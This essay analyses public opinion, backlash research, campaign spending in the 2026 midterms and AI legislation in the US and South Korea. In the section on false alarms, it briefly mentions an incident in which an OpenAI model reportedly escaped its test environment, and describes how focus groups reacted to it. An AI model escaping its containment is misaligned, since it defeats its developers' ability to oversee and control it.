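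The larger fear is that a company will change its chatbot's instructions to influence politics. Something like this happened in May 2025, when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were crude enough for users to notice at once. A bias as small as those Finke and Casper found would be much harder to spot, because it appears only when someone compares hundreds of answers from several companies' models, and a person asking one chatbot about AI regulation sees only one answer.

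## When persuasion produces backlash

Advocates and AI companies can lose support through their efforts to persuade people. Backlash is a measurable shift against a cause or its messengers that those efforts cause, so anyone who says a campaign backfired has to show that opinion would have been more favourable without it. Backlash can take several forms. People may hold on to a view more firmly because somebody contradicted it, or drop a cause because they now associate it with the other party. They may also stop believing people whose warnings don't come true, dislike protesters who break the law, or decide that whoever is warning them stands to gain.

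### Do people harden when contradicted?

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) popularized the idea that people hold a belief more strongly after reading facts that contradict it. They asked undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. In the first experiment, 130 students read about President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war. Some versions of the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely than those who did not to believe that Iraq had the weapons just before the invasion. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

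Only about a quarter of the students placed themselves right of centre, so the finding relied heavily on about 33 people split between two articles. Nyhan (2021) has since tried to correct the record in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, pointing out that the effect appeared in only two of the original five experiments and calling it extremely rare in practice.

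*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired, even on subjects that divide the parties.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, defined the effect more exactly. A person shows backlash if seeing evidence leaves their view further from what the evidence supports than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the evidence, so Guess and Coppock compared the average views of randomly assigned groups, separately for supporters and opponents of a policy. This test can prove backlash if a group's average moves away from what the evidence supports, but it can't rule backlash out, because a few people may move away even when their group's average moves closer.

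Guess and Coppock ran three experiments with about 4,000 Americans, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 went in the direction of the evidence. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight mistakes in the published paper, none of which changes that conclusion. The death penalty experiment reused materials from a well-known 1979 study in which students on both sides said that mixed evidence had made them more extreme. Guess and Coppock measured people's views before and after they read similar evidence, and found no backlash on either side.

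The few studies on AI include results that look like backlash but may have other causes. In AI Impacts' main poll, 15% of participants lowered their estimate of the danger after reading an argument that it was real. Some may have been resisting the argument, but people often give different numbers when asked for a percentage twice, and the poll had no group that answered twice without reading anything. The two self-described experts who became less worried at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied had heard both sides, so the other side may have persuaded them.

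Undecided people are the least likely to react to persuasion by becoming more opposed, since they have no position to defend. A weak argument is a greater danger to a campaign than a contradicted fact, because weak arguments sometimes pushed knowledgeable people in the opposite direction in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

### When a cause acquires a party

Nyhan now thinks false beliefs survive mainly because corrections fade while politicians keep repeating the falsehood. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska, falsely claimed that health reform would create "death panels". Congress then dropped a plan to pay doctors for discussing end-of-life care with patients, which had been popular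 in both parties. The government did not introduce the payments until 2015.

Climate change shows what backlash can do to a cause over decades. A similar backlash over AI would mean Republicans turning against safety rules because of who asks for them. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll suggests that this had not happened by then, and that which party supported a proposal more depended on how the pollster described it.

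| Proposal, likely voters, June 2026 | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| Formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led safety standards | 67% | 61% |
| Coordinating standards with other countries | 55% | 49% |

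Republicans were more supportive when a proposal sounded like defence, and Democrats when it sounded like government or diplomacy. Only the gap on export controls is big enough for a poll of this size to detect, but the pattern was consistent across six questions, which is some evidence that it is real. National-security testing and a safety review would involve much of the same work, so advocates may be able to choose which party finds it more appealing by how they describe it.

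The poll predates Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax. Since 2023, worry about extinction has grown among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. This widening gap doesn't show backlash, because conservatives haven't become less worried. Opposition to AI is also harder to assign to one party because it has leaders on both sides. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, describes the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon uniting against AI.

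For the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, researchers showed voters statements about AI by well-known people with the names removed, so the answers can't show how much support a cause loses because of its messenger.

### Alarms that do not come true

Weather forecasters provide the best evidence on false alarms, because they issue thousands of warnings and can count the mistaken ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.

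A single false alarm seems to do less harm. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the South Carolina coast, whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead, and the first false alarm had little effect on whether people left for the second storm.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Very frequent false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing them slightly made no clear difference. People who were also given the probability of frost followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

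Extinction could happen only once, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for warnings about it. A listener can still learn something from years without a catastrophe, and how much depends on what the warner said. Suppose a listener initially gives equal odds to the warner being right and to there being no danger at all. The table shows how confident that listener should be in the warner after three years without a catastrophe.

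| What the warner said | Chance of three quiet years if the warner is right | Listener's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance each year | 94% | 48% |
| A 10% chance each year | 73% | 42% |
| A 50% chance each year | 13% | 11% |
| Certain within three years | 0% | 0% |

When a predicted disaster hasn't happened, someone who warned of a small yearly chance should lose almost no credibility, while someone who named a date that has passed should lose all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because their claim is about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. But many listeners will not make these distinctions, and a headline may leave out the probability or the "if". Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing computers before the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people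 concluded that the danger had been invented.

People who warn of an AI catastrophe cannot count on the catastrophe to restore their reputation, because few people might survive it. They can gain credibility only from smaller predictions that come true, and Engagious's focus groups show how this might work. In July 2026 the firm's script told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August groups, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. However, the firm had also changed other parts of the script, and no group heard the new version without the story.

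In national polls, worry about extinction has not fallen among liberals or conservatives, so there is no sign yet that the public is tiring of the warnings. False alarms may be a bigger problem with legislators and journalists, who follow the warnings closely and remember the predicted dates.

### Militant protest and violence

Protesters who block roads or damage property usually make themselves less popular. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found this in six experiments on causes such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research, highly disruptive protest is likely to get the attention of people in power but risks losing the public.

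When one group provokes backlash, other groups in the same movement may benefit. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments in which 2,772 people read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group, which was always described in the same words. The first group either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood.

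| Average rating | First group peaceful | First group militant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group, out of 100 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group, out of 100 | 48.9 | 53.1 |

In the animal rights experiment, the moderates gained about a quarter as much support as the militants lost. What the other group demanded made no clear difference to support for the moderates. If that holds for AI, a group that peacefully calls for a permanent ban might not make a group that calls for testing look more reasonable, though advocates sometimes hope it will. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours finding a gain for the moderates, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily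 compare them. In real life, a movement's opponents work hard to make its groups look alike.

Protests that turn people against a movement can still help its cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Nylund and colleagues in which extreme protests reduced support for the movement but increased concern about climate change.

Just Stop Oil's campaign in Britain provides evidence from outside the laboratory. From 2022 to 2025 the group disrupted roads, sports events and museums to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, but 82% still agreed that climate change was an important issue. In a separate survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group,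 but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

Opinion on the licences changed while the group was in the news. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one, but by July more opposed it. Between 22% and 29% answered "don't know", enough to matter. Conservative voters moved most, after Conservative ministers had defended the licences as necessary for energy security and called Labour the political wing of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues think the ministers, rather than the protesters, changed those voters' minds, since few people knew what the protesters wanted. By February 2025 opinion had moved back.

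Just Stop Oil's unpopularity helped politicians who wanted tougher protest laws. In 2023 only 29% of the public favoured prison for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road, but in a 2024 survey most people approved of the long sentences given to the group's members.

Militant action over AI is still rare. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with a firebomb on 10 April 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the accused man's mental health emerged at a July court hearing. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, describes how students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August before about 13 of them were hauled out.

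The share of American adults who expect AI to do more harm than good in their lives was almost the same in Quinnipiac's March and September polls, taken before and after these events. So neither event seems to have made the public much friendlier to the technology. But the question doesn't measure whether people think worse of advocates. An attack by one man also differs from the organised tactics in the experiments, and its effect on peaceful campaigners could depend on whether the public thinks he was acting for them. Opponents of regulation therefore have a reason to suggest that he was, and advocates have a reason to condemn him quickly.

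### Warnings that look self-serving

One charge critics make against AI warnings is that they are advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Sceptics still cite OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2. In 2019 the company withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

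Another charge is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Roytburg reports that Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that rules help the largest companies because they can afford the safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff. For example, a hypothetical $5 million testing requirement would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 25% for a start-up that brings in $20 million.

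David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has attributed the alarm about AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu reports that in September Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

Parts of this are true. Anthropic has hired former Biden officials. The foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy has funded a large share of AI safety research and advocacy, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. But shared funding is common in politics and does not prove coordination. Who provides the money also does not affect whether the danger is real.

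The companies reply that their proposals would apply to their own most capable models. Altman said in 2023 that regulation should start above a capability threshold and leave small start-ups and open-source models alone. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei pointed out that the California law the company had supported exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million. Such thresholds weaken the charge but do not refute it, because they can still burden a rival that grows past them, and companies that help write a rule can influence where its threshold is set.

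Advocates who want a halt can reply more simply that a ban on more powerful systems would hurt the leading companies most. Many of these advocates distrust the companies' proposals as much as Sacks does.

Share prices provide a little evidence on who stands to gain. On 14 September, as investors weighed the possibility that the leading companies would slow down, Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3%, Meta and Alphabet rose, and cybersecurity firms such as CrowdStrike gained 15% or more. If the warnings were good advertising for the whole industry, the chipmakers should have risen too. The gains at Meta and Alphabet fit the idea that a slowdown by the leaders would help some of their competitors. One day's trading can't settle the question, and Trump's posts, which came out the same day, may also have affected prices.

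The public already suspects the companies, whatever their motives, and the main effect so far seems to be that people discount what executives say. Conservatives in Engagious's July groups did this but still supported all six policies described to them, whether or not they were worried about future catastrophe. It is unclear whether suspicion of the companies spreads to independent advocates. Many voters may not know which groups take money from whom, and Sacks's phrase encourages them to treat everyone who gives a warning as part of one organisation.

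### Does anger at AI help safety rules?

Advocates can benefit from anger at AI only if angry people want the rules that advocates propose. The AI Policy Institute found that 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would rather ban a local data centre than allow one with no AI rules. It also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a data centre with guardrails, but the only alternative in that question appears to have been a data centre without guardrails. When a ban was an option, only 47% of voters chose the regulated data centre.

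A campaign that uses this anger could therefore end up with a building ban instead of safety rules. It could also split its supporters. A fifth of voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to mandatory safety standards, and some of them might see a testing law as a surrender to the companies.

On the other hand, anger makes doing nothing unpopular. In the institute's poll, the unregulated option lost every pairing, even to bans. Anger should therefore help advocates when legislators are choosing between a safety law and no law, but hurt them when legislators can also choose a ban or a cheaper concession, such as lower electricity bills for people living near a data centre.

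Anger at institutions can also make people doubt that new rules will work. Some liberals in Engagious's August groups liked the proposals but expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Hou and colleagues' readers also lost confidence in safety testing after reading about catastrophe. Conservatives in the focus groups accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures, such as a way to shut down AI in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general. Advocates may meet less distrust if they describe one specific power and say who would use it than if they call for control in general.

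The companies' optimism didn't calm people. When Engagious tested a script against regulation, participants did not believe its claims about huge gains in health, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. The argument about China was more persuasive, particularly with some conservative men, who worried that American rules would not bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which would be much harder to achieve than an American testing law.

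## How undecided opinion affects elections and law

Most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI well before the November 2026 midterm elections, but by election day Congress had still not set safety standards for the most capable models. Two theories from political science help explain how such a large majority can fail to get a law.

### Business power when few people are watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands dealt with hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers object. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government. Few voters care about takeover law, so politicians gain little by mastering it. They rely instead on people who already understand the subject, most of whom work for the companies. Those people lobby, sit on the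 committees that draft the rules and explain the issue to the few journalists who cover it. Culpepper called this quiet politics. It ends when voters follow an issue closely for a sustained period, as many did with executives' pay, because politicians then have a reason to learn the subject and defy business.

AI companies have the advantage Culpepper describes, since they know far more about their models than any legislator does. But they disagree in public about regulation, and former employees and outside researchers can offer legislators a second opinion. The companies' influence should therefore be greatest on technical details, such as which models a law covers and who checks the safety tests.

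In 2025 Congress came close to banning state regulation of AI with little public attention. In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban. After a backlash in both parties, the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it, and even the ban's chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted for removal. Most voters had probably not followed the argument. Opposition from officials and campaigners seems to have been enough to defeat the ban, so an issue can become contested in Congress while most of the public knows little about it.

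### The thermostat

Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) offers a way to read polls that ask whether the government is doing too much or too little. In Wlezien's model, people compare the policy they want with the policy they think they have:

relative demand = preferred policy − actual policy

A poll measures only whether people want more or less of a policy than they have now. Wlezien tested the thermostatic model on American opinion about government spending and found that when spending rose, particularly on defence, public support for further increases fell.

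Suppose five equal groups of voters want the strictness of AI rules to be 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 5.2.

| Rules in force | Average relative demand | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | −0.8 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 4, after an accident raises every preference by 2 | 3.2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

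In the first row, everyone agrees that there is too little regulation, although the groups want very different amounts. The 68% of Americans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little may be just as divided about how much regulation is enough. If Congress passes a law and that figure then drops, opponents may call the drop a backlash, but it could happen without anyone changing their mind about the rules they want.

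The model works only if people notice what the government has done. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) and found that the public responded less clearly to policy where several levels of government shared responsibility. AI regulation in the United States is split this way, and someone who doesn't know whether Washington or the states should lead is unlikely to know which has acted.

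### What agreement on goals leaves open

Suppose Congress is considering two bills that both require safety standards for advanced AI. Under the first, a federal agency tests each model and can block its release, and states can add stricter rules. Under the second, companies test their own models and publish a summary, and the federal law preempts, or overrides, every state law on the subject. Legislators who vote for either bill can truthfully tell voters that they supported safety standards.

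About a third of Americans have no view on who should lead on regulation or who should have the final say on safety, so few voters would punish a legislator for choosing the second bill. Companies and advocates with views on these points care about them a great deal. Leading the Future, the largest industry-funded campaign network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

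Campaigners can still turn an obscure point into a grievance. In October 2026 Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, announced $4 million in advertising against four House Republicans who had voted for the budget bill containing the ban on state rules. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, reports that voters the group polled in the four districts were more concerned about efforts to block state regulation than about data centres. Those results are consistent with the large undecided share on whether states should lead, because "blocking" state rules sounds like having no rules, and a voter can object to that without preferring state governments to Washington. The group also paid for the polls and had an interest in the answer.

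### AI's rank among voters' priorities

AI ranked near the bottom of voters' priorities in 2026. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the October polls, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm.

| Poll of American voters, 2026 | Question | Answered AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October, national | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5%, joint 19th |
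| New York Times/Siena, October, battleground states | Most important issue for their vote | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1%, last on the list |

The economy came first in the national New York Times/Siena poll, with 22%. Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, and that it had affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. Voters' concern about AI is probably rising, but the ranking means little at these levels, because 1% of a poll of 1,000 voters is ten people.

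These questions also limit each voter to one issue. When Tomorrow Together's pollster asked about AI directly, majorities in all four districts said candidates' positions on it mattered to their vote. People say that about many issues when a pollster brings them up, so the answers are better evidence that AI could affect votes than that it did.

Politicians' interest grew much faster than voters'. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the technology industry, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats' advertisements attacked the industry or called for holding it accountable. Its report, *The AI Election* (2026), estimated that these advertisements cost $60 million, and found only two like them between 2020 and 2024. Many of the new ones were about data centres, tax breaks or politicians' links to billionaires rather than the safety of AI, but one in Montana showed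 the researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, just behind foreign policy.

### What the campaign groups spent

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI policy. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. Both support candidates from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

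Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and had just over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future and Public First, the network that wanted more regulation, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Even if all of Leading the Future's $28.4 million went to primaries, Public First must have spent at least $22 million there.

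Over $20 million of the primary money went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If Leading the Future wanted a representative who would leave the industry alone, its spending failed, though it may have frightened other legislators who were considering similar bills.

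Curi (2026) reports in *Three midterm tests of AI's political influence* that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. This makes sense if the aim was to elect friendly legislators, because voters care more about prices and health care. But as a result, tens of millions of dollars in spending did little to help undecided people form a view on AI, and the winners could not claim that voters had endorsed their position on it. Smaller groups did focus their message on AI, including Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group that had spent $1.2 million by mid-October opposing candidates supported by Leading the Future.

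In the general election the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election seats. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives another reason, that industry groups give modest sums to candidates who are certain to win to gain their loyalty. Both explanations could be true. Gaining goodwill from safe incumbents also suits quiet politics, because it makes it easier to discuss a bill's details with them in private.

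### How the candidates fared

Democrats won control of both houses by large margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The table shows results for some candidates whom AI groups supported or opposed. Most of the data comes from White's tally, but the New York and South Carolina amounts come from Stan.

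| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8m for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
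| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Safety groups did better overall, but Republicans' poor showing almost everywhere could also explain the results, and more simply. Stan notes that most Republicans supported by either network lost. Marques lost despite Public First's spending, and Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost despite Leading the Future's. In a year that favoured Republicans, the same spending might have produced nearly the opposite results.

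The journalist Shakeel Hashim judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The size of the Democratic victory supports this. If 1% of voters had chosen on AI alone, and all of them would otherwise have voted for the other side, they would have moved the margin between two candidates by 2 points, which is enough to decide only a very close race.

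Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded instead that anger over data centres had contributed to the Democratic victories. The two views overlap, because a voter who is angry about an electricity bill and blames a data centre might tell a pollster that the economy drove their vote. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among their reasons for voting, yet when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. No poll can separate how much of a vote was about AI and how much was about the cost of living.

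### Data-centre votes and bans

Opinion turned into law much faster on data centres. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local contests about them, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed review requirement.

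Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 data centre contests in Ohio. The cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and towns including Granville and Piqua banned them entirely. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, reports that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

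The 40 wins out of 41 local measures overstate national opposition, because such measures usually reach the ballot where people are already organised against a project. Some were only advisory. But an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition in Ohio went well beyond the places that voted.

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the country's first statewide data centre moratorium. According to Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*, it pauses environmental permits for the largest ("hyperscale") data centres. The pause lasts a year while officials write new rules. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide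 data center moratorium*, quotes the governor's concerns about utility bills, water and noise.

Hochul acted within weeks of the rise in opposition that Annenberg measured between its two surveys. She didn't need the legislature to pass a bill because the state already issued the permits. Town councils also already control what people build on their land. Nobody had to create a new agency or decide what counts as a dangerous model, and voters could support or oppose a building without knowing anything about AI. Concern about advanced AI has none of these advantages. For example, a town can't test a model that a company trains in another state.

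The votes may still slow AI development. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned data-centre capacity in the United States. If the votes do slow development, the public will have restrained the industry mainly through an issue that most safety advocates did not choose.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The forecast bill would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models, and would preempt state laws less. Passing it would be harder than the size of the Democratic victory suggests. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds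 of both houses, which would require about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

Trump might sign. Hashim thinks the defeat and companies' reluctance to offend a Democratic Congress could change Trump's mind. But Trump wrote in September that AI needed no control except a strong and smart president, and the Republicans who lost will not be in Congress to vote in 2027.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe several groups in the party. Progressives want moratoriums and protection for workers, while members closer to business would slow advanced AI instead of banning it. Others would start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have, or require independent audits of the most capable models. One party insider told them, "There is no plan." Voters have given these politicians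 little guidance, so the outcome will depend heavily on which legislators write the bill and whom they consult.

Investigations don't need the president's signature. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects subpoenas early in 2027, after committees organise and adopt their rules. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries lawmakers have promised. On 23 November, for example, Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker of the House, promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. WilmerHale also expects questions about how AI companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Televised hearings could keep AI in the news for months, and in Culpepper's account, business influence weakens when an issue gets that kind of attention.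 The hearings could also make AI a partisan issue, since Democrats will be questioning a Republican administration.

### South Korea's quiet law

South Korea shows that a country can pass an AI law without much public pressure. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 separate bills, by 260 votes to 1. The next day it impeached the acting president. Few Koreans were probably following AI policy that month, and they were not especially worried about AI. When Poushter and colleagues surveyed 25 countries a few months later, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in the survey.

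Much of the act promotes the industry. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, to take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, and to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Civil-society groups had asked for bans on some uses, like those in the European Union's AI Act, but the Assembly included none. The result fits Culpepper's argument, although Korean start-ups complained that even these duties were too heavy.

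The act took effect in January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It had also set by decree the amount of computing power above which a model's developer must meet the safety duties. Officials said at the time that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria.
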